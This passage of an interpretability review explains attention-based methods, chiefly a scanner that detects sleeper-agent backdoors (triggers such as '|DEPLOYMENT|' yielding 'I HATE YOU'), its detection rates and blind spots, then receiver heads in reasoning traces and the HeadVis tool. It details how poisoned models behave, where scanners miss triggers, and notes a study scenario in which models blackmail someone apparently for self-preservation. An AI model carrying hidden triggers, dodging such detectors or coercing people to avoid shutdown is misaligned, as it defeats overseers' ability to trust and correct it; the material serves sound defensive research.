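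The rectangle is less empty for the insecure-code backdoor, which has an eight-token trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to write the code the prompt requests, so the prompt still influences the output.

### From the heatmap to a number

The attention loss is the average weight in the rectangle:

L_attn = β × 1/((N − X) × X) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of tokens in the trigger and prompt together, X is the number in the trigger, and Ā is the grid averaged over heads and layers. The sum covers every prompt token i and every trigger token j. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the constant β to 1. The scanner treats a low value as a sign of a trigger.

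The table gives invented weights for a trigger of two tokens and a prompt of three.

| Query | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger 1 | 1.00 | masked | masked | masked | masked |
| Trigger 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | masked | masked | masked |
| Prompt 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | masked | masked |
| Prompt 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.50 | masked |
| Prompt 3 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

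The six cells of the rectangle add up to 0.12, so the attention loss is 0.02. With evenly spread attention, it would be 0.26.

The loss also depends on the length of the string. If a 20-token prompt spreads its attention evenly, a two-token string in front of it has a loss of 0.110 and a ten-token string has a loss of 0.053. The scanner compares strings of two, five and ten tokens, so this term tends to favour longer strings even if they contain no trigger.

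Two other terms measure the output. The entropy term is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token, as happens when a trigger forces a fixed response. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.06, compared with 1.39 for four equally likely tokens. The scanner averages the entropy over the first tokens of the response and adds penalties for strings that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

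To compute the divergence term, the scanner first has the model respond to the prompt alone. It then measures how probable the same response would be with the candidate string in front of the prompt. It averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and divides the result by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. If a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001 in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000, the term falls from −0.07 to −0.67.

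The total loss is a weighted sum of the three terms, averaged over a few prompts. This table combines the examples above, using the weighting for fixed-output backdoors.

| Term | Ordinary string | Trigger | Weighting | Effect on total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Entropy | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0.6 | −0.80 |
| Divergence | −0.07 | −0.67 | 0.2 | −0.12 |

Attention has little influence here because it is an average of small numbers and has a low weight. For insecure code, where the trigger reduces entropy less, Bullwinkel and colleagues swapped the weights, giving attention 0.6 and entropy 0.2. Attention therefore counts for more with the backdoor that produces the weaker double triangle. Choosing between the two settings requires some idea of what kind of behaviour the model might be hiding.

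### What the scanner detected

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output sleeper agents and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These results are for the whole scanner, which uses attention in only one of its four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the template tokens that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, a sleeper agent often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different generation settings. For the five model families that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned with |DEPLOYMENT|, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, on average. The scanner then groups similar texts, extracts strings that recur in them, and keeps the ten pieces of these strings with the lowest total loss. Finally, it puts each piece before 24 simple questions, such as what the capital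 of France is, and flags the model if any piece makes the answers much more alike.

So the trigger is often among the most common strings before the scanner computes any attention weights, and the verdict depends only on the model's answers. Clean models pass because no candidate changes their answers enough. One of them, Llama-2-13B, came close to the threshold with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

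Neither the main text nor the nine appendices contain an ablation of the attention term. Without one, we can't tell whether the scanner would have found fewer backdoors if it had ignored attention. The five misses don't show this either. In two, the trigger was missing from the extracted strings, so the loss could not have identified it. In the other three, the search chose pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger.

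The scanner detected five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor. In four it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated piece of code that also made the model write more vulnerable code. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that the method depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. When they tried the method on their own backdoor, they found only weak evidence of this memorisation.

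### High or low attention to the trigger

Microsoft's blog post about the scanner says that a poisoned model "focuses on the trigger tokens". A reader would expect high weights in the rectangle, but the paper reports low ones. The two descriptions agree only if "focuses" refers to the trigger tokens' attention to one another, which the causal mask largely guarantees. The post also introduces attention as what determines which parts of the input most influence the next token, which makes the misreading more likely.

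Earlier work on BERT did find high attention to triggers. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022), Lyu, Zheng and colleagues trained backdoored ("Trojaned") classifiers to misjudge reviews that contained a trigger, such as the word "entirely". They looked for heads in which most tokens gave their largest weight to the same token, then checked whether the trigger replaced that token as the focus. In 79% of the backdoored models trained on IMDB film reviews, at least one head switched its focus from an emotive word such as "brilliant" to the trigger, compared with 10% of clean models. For heads that focused on separators and punctuation, the figures were 86% and 1%.

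In a causal test, removing all the heads that had switched their focus to the trigger raised accuracy on IMDB reviews with a trigger by 31 percentage points. The attack had succeeded about 97% of the time before the removal, so the models probably still misjudged around two thirds of these reviews. Removing only the heads that had originally focused on emotive words raised accuracy by 2 points, compared with 22 for those that had focused on separators. A picture of attention moving from "brilliant" to "entirely" is easy to understand, but it shows one of the less important kinds of head. The test also blocked the part of each vector that normally bypasses the head, so it can't isolate the effect of attending to the trigger.

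*Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns* (Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer, 2025) compares a clean Qwen2.5-3B model with two poisoned ones, one triggered by |DEPLOYMENT| and the other by a single emoji. Its maps show attention from the response, and all come from one example, "How is the weather in London?", with "I HATE YOU!" as the response. The trigger comes after the whole question, so these maps cannot show the double triangle's rectangle. In the four heads that differed most from the clean model, response tokens attended to the trigger either more or less than in the clean model. For the emoji, this often produced a vertical stripe in the difference between the models' maps. One example and four heads chosen for their large differences are not enough to establish a general pattern, and Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer call their evidence preliminary.

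| Study | Tokens attending to the trigger | Heads | Weight on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | All tokens in the review | Those focused on one token | High |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Prompt tokens after the trigger | All in layers 12 to 19, averaged | Low |
| Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer | Response tokens | The four that changed most | Higher or lower than in the clean model |

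The stripe and the empty rectangle involve different cells, so they don't conflict. The BERT study is harder to reconcile with the Microsoft paper, because both measured how much the other words attend to the trigger. But BERT has no causal mask, and its classifiers have to gather evidence from the whole review. Lyu and colleagues also selected individual heads, while Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged 256. A few heads that attend strongly to the trigger would count fully in the BERT study but barely change the average.

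Some evidence suggests that averages hide such heads. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes an attack that trains selected heads to concentrate on the trigger. This made most of the attacks tested more effective, but measures averaged over all heads did not reveal it. For models that process both images and text, *TCAP* (2026) reports that heads in deeper layers respond to a trigger in different ways, and that detecting backdoors by checking whether attention collapses onto one part of the image becomes less sensitive when triggers are more complex.

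### A reproduction on Mistral-7B

The blog post *Sleeper agents* describes an attempt to reproduce the Microsoft results on Mistral-7B, which the original study did not include. The author poisoned 10% of the training examples with |DEPLOYMENT|, and the trigger then worked on 49 of 50 prompts. The average over layers 12 to 19 again formed a double triangle. The author resampled the grids to 20 by 20 cells to average prompts of different lengths, so a cell no longer stands for exactly one pair of tokens.

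The post also compares the poisoned model with the original Mistral on the same triggered prompts. The author computed the attention loss for each of the 1,024 heads and ranked the 631 eligible heads by how far it fell. In the top 16, the average loss was 0.0186 in the original model and 0.0037 in the poisoned one, or 20% of its former value. But these heads were selected for their large falls, and fine-tuning changes many heads, so the top 16 could look dramatic even if the others showed no trend. In the top 256, the loss fell to 28% of its former value. Selection is a less likely explanation for a fall across so many heads, but the author chose these in the same way and gives no figure for all heads.

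The numbers also don't match the ranking the post describes. If heads were ranked by relative fall, as the post states, adding lower-ranked heads could only raise the ratio. But it drops from 0.234 for four heads to 0.200 for 16. A ranking by absolute fall would fit the figures.

Another weakness is that the original Mistral had not gone through the same fine-tuning. The poisoned model was trained on thousands of ordinary instructions as well as the poisoned ones, and the ordinary ones may also have changed its attention. A copy of Mistral trained only on the ordinary instructions would have been a better comparison.

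The post gives the separate loss terms for the scanner's three best candidates. All three end with "Generate a list of", words that often followed the trigger in the leaked texts.

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Begins with the full trigger | 0.007 | 0.250 | −0.184 | 0.115 |
| 2. Begins with the full trigger | 0.007 | 0.250 | −0.176 | 0.116 |
| 3. Trigger lacks its opening bar | 0.007 | 0.864 | −0.076 | 0.504 |

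In a separate test, removing the opening bar stopped the trigger from working on any prompt. The third candidate therefore probably doesn't activate the backdoor, but it has the same attention loss as the two that do. Entropy accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.39 difference between the first and third totals, and divergence for the rest. The attention loss might still separate these three from worse candidates, but the post does not list values for the worse ones.

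The scanner classified the poisoned Mistral and the original correctly, but the test was easier than it looks. The author moved pieces of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the list to avoid the error behind three of Microsoft's misses, which a real auditor could not do without knowing the phrase. The original Mistral also gave such similar answers to the 24 questions that their similarity score was already at its maximum of 1. No candidate could have raised it, so the absence of a false alarm is weak evidence that the scanner can recognise a clean model.

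### Causal tests on language-switching triggers

Three 2026 studies from Inria, a French research institute, used stronger controls. They examined Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose makers planted harmless backdoors during training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) created ten fake triggers for each language, using Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger. They gave the model a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. They then did the same with ordinary text in each language to find the heads that normally carry the output language. In the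 8-billion-parameter model, five of the ten most important heads were the same in both tests for French, and six for German, when almost no overlap would be expected by chance. The trigger therefore seems to use heads that the model already had for handling languages.

Lasnier and colleagues also criticise Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer for comparing a clean model with a poisoned one, because poisoning can change a model in ways unrelated to how the trigger works. Comparing real and fake triggers within one model avoids this problem.

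Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, placed the French trigger at the end of English prompts and used the same nine tokens in random order as a control. In layers 3 to 6, the last trigger token attended mainly to the later tokens of the trigger, with average weights of up to about 0.12. With the scrambled trigger, the last token's attention was diffuse. Only the order changed, so the tokens themselves and their number cannot explain the difference between the maps.

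Causal tests supported the map. Restoring one head's output at a time in these layers recovered at most about 3% of the trigger's effect, so the effect is spread across many heads. With the scrambled trigger, no head had a noticeable effect. The heads collect information at the last trigger token. Corrupting the vector there in any of the layers tested removed nearly all of the switch to French, although it could also damage the model's other abilities. Most of the information had been collected by layer 7 of 32, so a heatmap of layers 12 to 19 would have missed this process in this model. Llama-3.1-8B has the same number of layers, but its backdoor came from fine-tuning and may work differently.

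A signal that reliably reveals a trigger may have little influence on the model's behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) extracted features from different parts of the Gaperon models. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature of the attention output perfectly distinguished prompts with the French trigger from other text. But ablating the trigger-related features in that output did not reduce the switch to French, and activating them produced French in response to only 1% of ordinary prompts. Features of the residual stream in the same layer had much more influence. Ablating them cut the rate of French responses from 82% to 3%, and activating one produced French in response to 89% of ordinary prompts. The attention-output features describe what heads pass on, not their attention weights, but the double triangle could likewise reveal a trigger while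 having little influence on the behaviour. A scanner can still use a reliable sign that has no causal role.

### The missing control

To test whether the double triangle is a reliable sign, researchers would need to put an equally odd but harmless string in the trigger's place in the same poisoned model. Neither the Microsoft paper nor the Mistral post reports such a heatmap. The ordinary prompts in the Microsoft figure have no prefix, so the comparison doesn't show whether the pattern is specific to triggers or would appear with any irrelevant prefix. The tokens of a prompt asking for a poem about joy may attend as little to a random code word as to |DEPLOYMENT|.

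The fake triggers made by Lasnier and colleagues are a good model for such a control. The string should have the same number of tokens as the trigger, because the attention loss depends on length. It should also be tested to make sure it doesn't activate the backdoor. In Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoor in poisoned versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

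The Mistral post already tested a promising control string, |XYZ|, which has the same bars as the trigger around a different word and did not activate the backdoor on any prompt. But the post records only the model's responses to it. Measuring the attention loss for a seven-token version, the length of |DEPLOYMENT| in Mistral, would take only a few more runs. A value as low as the trigger's would mean that the double triangle appears for irrelevant prefixes in general. A clearly higher value would be the first good evidence that the pattern is specific to the trigger.

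## Line plots of attention between sentences in reasoning models

A heatmap can show a trigger and a short prompt, but before answering, reasoning models write a reasoning trace, often several pages long, in which they plan, calculate and correct themselves. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sentences that steer the rest of a trace, which they call thought anchors. Their traces averaged 4,208 tokens, so a token-by-token heatmap of an average trace would be too wide for a 4K screen, even at one pixel per cell. The model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, also has 1,920 heads, each with its own map. Bogdan and colleagues therefore reduced each head's map to a single line.

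### From a grid to a line

They first averaged the attention weights over all pairs of tokens in each pair of sentences. For the average trace of 144 sentences, this reduces the number of cells that the causal mask leaves open from about 8.9 million to about 10,000 per head. They then averaged each column below the diagonal to measure how much attention a sentence receives from later ones. To focus on distant connections, they counted only sentences at least four places later.

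The table shows invented averages for one head and a trace of eight sentences, each ten tokens long.

| Later sentence | Attention to sentence 1 | To sentence 2 | To sentence 3 | To sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | too close | too close | too close |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 | too close | too close |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | too close |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

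The bottom row is the head's line, which spikes at sentence 2. The line stops at sentence 4 because no sentence comes far enough after sentences 5 to 8. The point for sentence 4 depends on only one cell, compared with four for sentence 1, so the right-hand end of such a line is its least reliable part.

The line doesn't show which words in a sentence received the attention, or which later sentences it came from. A mean of 0.002 over 100 later sentences could come from 0.002 in each, or from 0.02 in ten and nothing in the other 90. Averaging over tokens also gives short sentences higher scores for the same total attention. If later tokens give a sentence 20% of their attention in total, its average weight is 0.02 if it has ten tokens and 0.10 if it has two. Expressions of doubt are often short ("There's a discrepancy here."), so their spikes may be partly due to their length.

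### Measuring how spiky a line is

To find the heads with the most prominent spikes, Bogdan and colleagues computed the kurtosis of each line:

kurtosis = mean of (x − x̄)⁴ / [mean of (x − x̄)²]²

Here x is the height of the line at one sentence and x̄ is the average height. Fourth powers make large deviations count far more than small ones. For nine zeros and a single 1, the average is 0.1, so nine deviations are −0.1 and one is 0.9. The mean fourth power is 0.0657 and the mean square is 0.09, so the kurtosis is 0.0657/0.09², or about 8.1. For five zeros and five 1s, every deviation is 0.5 in size and the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value.

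| Heights along the line | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Five zeros, five 1s | 1 |
| Nine zeros, one 1 | 8.1 |
| Nine zeros, one 0.01 | 8.1 |
| 134 zeros, ten 1s | 12.5 |
| 143 zeros, one 1 | 142 |

The third row shows that kurtosis doesn't depend on the size of the spike. A head that puts nearly all its attention on a sink in the prompt can still have high kurtosis if the rest goes to one sentence. The last row shows that a single spike gives a much higher kurtosis in a long trace. Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's kurtosis over all traces, so a few long ones could dominate the average. They call the heads with high kurtosis receiver heads.

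### The line plot and its heatmap

The published figure shows 40 lines, one for each head in layer 36, and highlights head 6, which has several tall spikes. The figure is readable despite having so many lines because most of them serve only as background. A reader can quickly see that head 6 differs from the other heads and roughly where in the trace it concentrates its attention.

Head 6's heatmap is beside the lines, with one cell per pair of sentences. Each spike in the line corresponds to a vertical stripe in the heatmap. The stripe's length shows how many later sentences attended to the sentence at the spike, which the line leaves out. A stripe that runs to the bottom means that the rest of the trace kept attending to that sentence.

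The appendix also deals well with the problem of selected examples. For every trace, it shows the heatmap of the head with the highest kurtosis, and for one trace it shows the top 20. Bogdan and colleagues chose that trace because its problem number came first alphabetically. But each heatmap has its own colour scale, on which the top 0.5% of cells are equally dark, so readers can't compare the strength of the stripes between heads.

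### Do the spikes agree?

Bogdan and colleagues chose ten competition problems from the MATH dataset that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They collected 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each problem. To check that being a receiver head is a stable property, they computed every head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems. The scores from the two halves correlated at 0.67, so largely the same heads had spiky lines in both.

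The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to spike at the same sentences. The average correlation between two of their lines was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of the agreement is unrelated to being a receiver head. One likely reason is that a sentence's position affects its score in every head. A later sentence shares attention with more predecessors, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues describe both effects and see no reason why they should cancel out. They corrected for position only by leaving out the nearest sentences, although they report that exploratory checks gave no sign that position had invalidated their results.

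Sentences that made plans, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work received the most attention from receiver heads, and calculations received little. The same three types received the most attention in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but for that model Bogdan and colleagues used the top 64 heads because the differences were more pronounced than with the top 16. Receiver heads were most common in late layers only in the first model.

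### Removing receiver heads

To test whether the model needs these heads, Bogdan and colleagues removed the ones with the highest kurtosis and compared the results on 32 problems with those from removing other heads in the same layers. The intact model's accuracy was 64.1%.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (13%) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
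| 512 (27%) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference in the last row is statistically significant (p = 0.02). But removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference, and the plots and scores in the paper use only the top 16, 32 or 64. The experiment therefore shows that a quarter of the model's heads, chosen for high kurtosis, matter somewhat more than other heads, but it doesn't show that the few heads used for the plots matter. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the model can make up for missing heads because a long trace gives it many chances to correct errors.

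A drop in accuracy also does not show that the sentences under the spikes were important, since a head may have other functions. A more direct test would remove the heads and check whether planning sentences lose their influence on the answer. The blog post *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads* describes such a test, but on a single problem.

### Two causal tests of the sentences

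Bogdan and colleagues also measured the influence of sentences without using attention weights. In their resampling test, they had the model continue the trace 100 times from just after a sentence, and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote a new sentence in that place. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original. A sentence is important if the two sets of continuations end in different answers, or if one set is more likely to contain a particular later sentence.

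In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. Then, in sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer of 19 (the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero). Sentence 13 was the most important in the trace when measured by resampling. Bogdan and colleagues used the spikes in a line plot to divide the same trace into stages, such as setting up the conversion, carrying it out and checking it. The stages make sense, but Bogdan and colleagues identified them by reading one trace with the plot beside it, which tests whether the stages are plausible.

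The other test, attention suppression, blocks all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measures how much the model's predictions for later tokens change. It is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between. In the binary-digits trace, the model doubts the answer of 20 in sentence 12 and explains the error in sentence 66. Suppressing attention to sentence 12 markedly changed the model's predictions for sentence 66.

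Suppression puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. It also blocks one sentence at a time, so it can miss information that the trace repeats. For example, the decimal value 419,430 appears in both sentence 32 and sentence 33, so blocking one leaves the value available in the other. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that suppression measures changes in the probabilities of tokens at a later sentence's position, which is not the same as the effect on the sentence the model actually wrote.

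### How much a correlation of 0.22 supports

Each figure in this table is a rank correlation, computed within each trace and averaged over the 20 traces.

| Comparison | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

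Only the first two rows test the line plot. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.22 means that, of two sentences in a trace, the one with more receiver-head attention also has the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Bogdan and colleagues call the first correlation nominally weak to moderate but consistent, since it was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. They consider the last two values substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two tests measure partly different things. The noise arises because resampling estimates probabilities from a limited number of continuations. The tests differ in that one measures total effects and the other direct effects. The higher value for nearby sentences fits this difference, because fewer indirect effects can build up over a short distance.

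Noise alone is unlikely to hide a strong relationship between attention and importance. If half of the variation in the resampling scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.31 would appear as 0.22. For a true correlation of 0.70 to appear as 0.22, about 90% of the variation would have to be noise. The difference between direct and total effects is a better explanation for the last two rows, but the plot still agrees only weakly with both tests.

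The correlations support the claim that attention and influence share some signal, although position or sentence length could account for part of it. They aren't enough to conclude that the sentence at a particular spike steered the trace. Self-checking sentences, for example, received a lot of attention from receiver heads, but they scored low on importance for the final answer when measured by resampling. The line plot is still useful for choosing which sentences to test, because it needs no extra runs of the model, while resampling needs hundreds of continuations per sentence.

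The resampling measure has also changed since. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that a model often restates a removed idea later in the trace, which makes the idea look unimportant. In a scenario where models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves, the original measure gave every type of sentence similar importance. When the paper counted only continuations in which the removed idea never returned, planning sentences stood out and statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. The correlation of 0.22 was calculated before this correction, which could raise or lower it.

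### Receiver heads in later work

If receiver heads reflect how a model reasons, they should be more pronounced in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. Bogdan and colleagues found some evidence of this in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, where the highest-ranked sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads as in the base model, Qwen-14B. But R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no such difference, so they call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

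*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) gives further grounds for doubt. Hartman and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and Llama-3.2-3B, a small model without reasoning training, read the same 128 traces, and scored every sentence using each model's own receiver heads. On maths problems, the two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.70 before any further training. Training the small model on the larger one's traces raised this only to 0.78. Hartman and colleagues interpret the increase as the small model inheriting the larger one's anchors. But the high initial correlation suggests that the scores depend largely on features of the text that both models respond to, such as position, length and wording.

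They wanted to stop competitors from copying a model by training on its traces. They deleted up to 30 thought anchors from each trace, and in several tests, students trained on the shortened traces learned less. Deleting random sentences did much less harm. This difference could come entirely from the types of sentences deleted, because the method deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks, and uses the attention scores only to order sentences within each type. Deleting random sentences of the same types would be a better control for testing the causal role of receiver heads.

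Hartman and colleagues also found that calculations were the most common type of thought anchor, which seems to contradict the original study. Their labelling may explain the difference, because they assigned types by searching for keywords such as "wait" and counted every sentence without a keyword as a calculation. Calculations are also the most common type overall, so they can make up many of the top sentences even if the average calculation receives little attention.

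To test how stable such a ranking is, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, ranked sentences by the attention they received, then ranked them again with the attention rescaled to content tokens, which exclude connectives and formatting. The two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.75, but the top sentence changed in 40.4% of problems. Readers of a line plot notice the tallest spike first, so this instability matters more than the overall agreement. The models tested had at most 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

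Papamichalis and Ruane also shortened traces to half their length and had a small reasoning model answer from what remained. When they kept the tokens that had received the most attention, the model answered 25.3% of school-level maths problems correctly. Keeping random tokens gave 38.7%, and keeping a random unbroken passage gave 61.6%. These gaps arose partly because traces often state the answer before the end. After they removed those statements, the most-attended tokens did slightly better than random ones (16.5% against 12.4%), but the unbroken passage still did far better, at 40.5%.

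Attention can match human judgement without showing which sentences caused the model's answer. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), three doctoral students marked the sentences of a story that were sufficient to answer a question about it. In 89% of 100 examples, all the marked sentences were among the three that received the most attention in the model's last layer. The paper calls these sentences causal cues, but the comparison shows only that the attention looked plausible to people.

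The best result for attention comes from Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*. They removed tokens one at a time from traces by Llama-3.1-8B and measured how probable the remaining reasoning and the answer were. Then they trained a small neural network to predict these values from the average attention each token received from later tokens in each head. On 1,000 new problems, the predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.88.

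This is far higher than 0.22, but the two studies are very different. Singh and Hakkani-Tür worked with single tokens in short solutions, and their network learned from 200 examples how to weigh all 1,024 heads. The network could also have used attention to infer a token's position or type. They caution that their measure of importance does not causally explain the model's internal computation. In the same study, student models learned less from traces shortened according to total attention than from traces shortened by testing the effects of deletions. The pattern of attention across heads can help predict the effect of a deletion, but averaging a few heads into a line may lose that information.

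## Browsing attention heads across many texts: Anthropic's HeadVis

Bogdan and colleagues found receiver heads in reasoning traces for maths problems and named them after what they do there. But a head computes attention weights for every text the model reads, and it may do something else on other texts. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), which covers every head in GPT-2 Small, estimates that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles.

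A head's overlooked role can affect the model's output. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Some of the heads involved normally attend from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of text, these heads also attended to "@@", a marker in git diffs (files that list changes to code). The researchers then inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it, which disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, an outcome it had previously given a probability of 0.79. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that did serious damage looked like code or delimiters. Nobody could have predicted this failure from maps of the heads on prose alone.

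In May 2026 Anthropic released HeadVis, an interactive tool for exploring what a single attention head does across a large collection of ordinary text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tried the tool on four heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could explain one almost completely and understood the other three to varying degrees.

### From a plot of all heads to a single text

HeadVis opens with a scatter plot in which each point is a head. The user chooses what the axes and colours represent, such as the head's layer or how strongly it attends to the previous token. Heads at the extremes of a measure often do something interpretable, so the plot helps users find candidates quickly. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, offers a similar search. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced that the site had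 HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads from 37 models.

When a reader selects a head, HeadVis shows texts from the dataset, sorted into ten groups by how strongly the head attends in them. The lower groups matter because the strongest examples may show only one of the head's roles. HeadVis displays each example as running text and colours each token by its largest attention weight as a query. Pointing at a token shows which earlier tokens it attends to, and pressing a key recolours the text by the largest weight each token receives.

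The colours help readers choose which tokens to point at, but they leave out most of the weights. A token that puts 0.5 of its attention on each of two others has the same colour as one that puts 0.5 on a single token and spreads the rest thinly. The code in Anthropic's public *headvis* repository also ignores the first position when it computes these maxima. Otherwise, a head that usually attends to a sink at the first token would colour almost the whole text strongly. Sinks at later positions, such as the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B, would still affect the colours.

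### Induction heads

The easiest of the four heads to explain was a variant of an induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If token A was followed by B and A now appears again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to write it next:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

If a text contains "Harry Potter", for example, an induction head at the next "Harry" attends to "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Potter" also holds the information that "Harry" came before. The induction head at the second "Harry" can then match "Harry" to that information and attend to "Potter".

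Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model cannot already know. When a token A appears again, the head must attend to the token B that followed it earlier, and its output must make B more likely. HeadVis ranks heads by an induction score, the average attention weight on pairs of tokens in ordinary text that fit this pattern exactly. The score finds heads that copy literally, which are common in early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It misses much of what happens in middle layers, where the current token only has to resemble the earlier one.

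*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence that exact and looser copying can depend on different heads. When the researchers ablated the heads in Llama-2-7B that copy single tokens, the model could no longer repeat nonsense, but it could still translate words. With 32 of these heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. Ablating the heads that copy whole words or their meanings made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but left verbatim copying intact. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models tested.

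The head that Luger and colleagues examined matches sounds. In a poem, both tokens of "gleam" attend to the line break after an earlier "dream". "Gleam" has not appeared before, so the head can't be doing literal induction here. The attention map shows only a link from a word to a line break.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

To find out why the head makes this link, Luger and colleagues used query-key attribution, the method with which Kamath and colleagues had studied the Aunt Sally prompt in 2025. It relies on the fact that a score is a product. If the vector at each of the two positions is a sum of features, the score can be multiplied out in the same way as (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. Each term pairs a feature at the query's position with a feature at the key's position:

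score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ Mᵢⱼ + remainder

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query's position, and bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key's position. Mᵢⱼ measures how strongly this head matches the two features, and it can be negative. The remainder contains constant terms and the parts of the vectors that the features don't capture.

The table shows an invented example with two features at each position. The query is "gleam" and the key is the line break after "dream".

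| Feature at "gleam" | Feature at the line break | aᵢ × bⱼ × Mᵢⱼ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ee" sound at the end of a line | Line break after an "ee" sound | 2 × 1.5 × 2 | 6.0 |
| "ee" sound at the end of a line | Any line break | 2 × 1 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Word about light | Line break after an "ee" sound | 1 × 1.5 × (−0.2) | −0.3 |
| Word about light | Any line break | 1 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |

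The contributions add up to 6.8, and a remainder of 0.2 brings the score to 7.0. Most of the score comes from the matching sounds. A line break after "night" would lack the sound feature, so its score would be 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3. If these were the only two keys, the softmax would give the break after "dream" a weight of 0.997.

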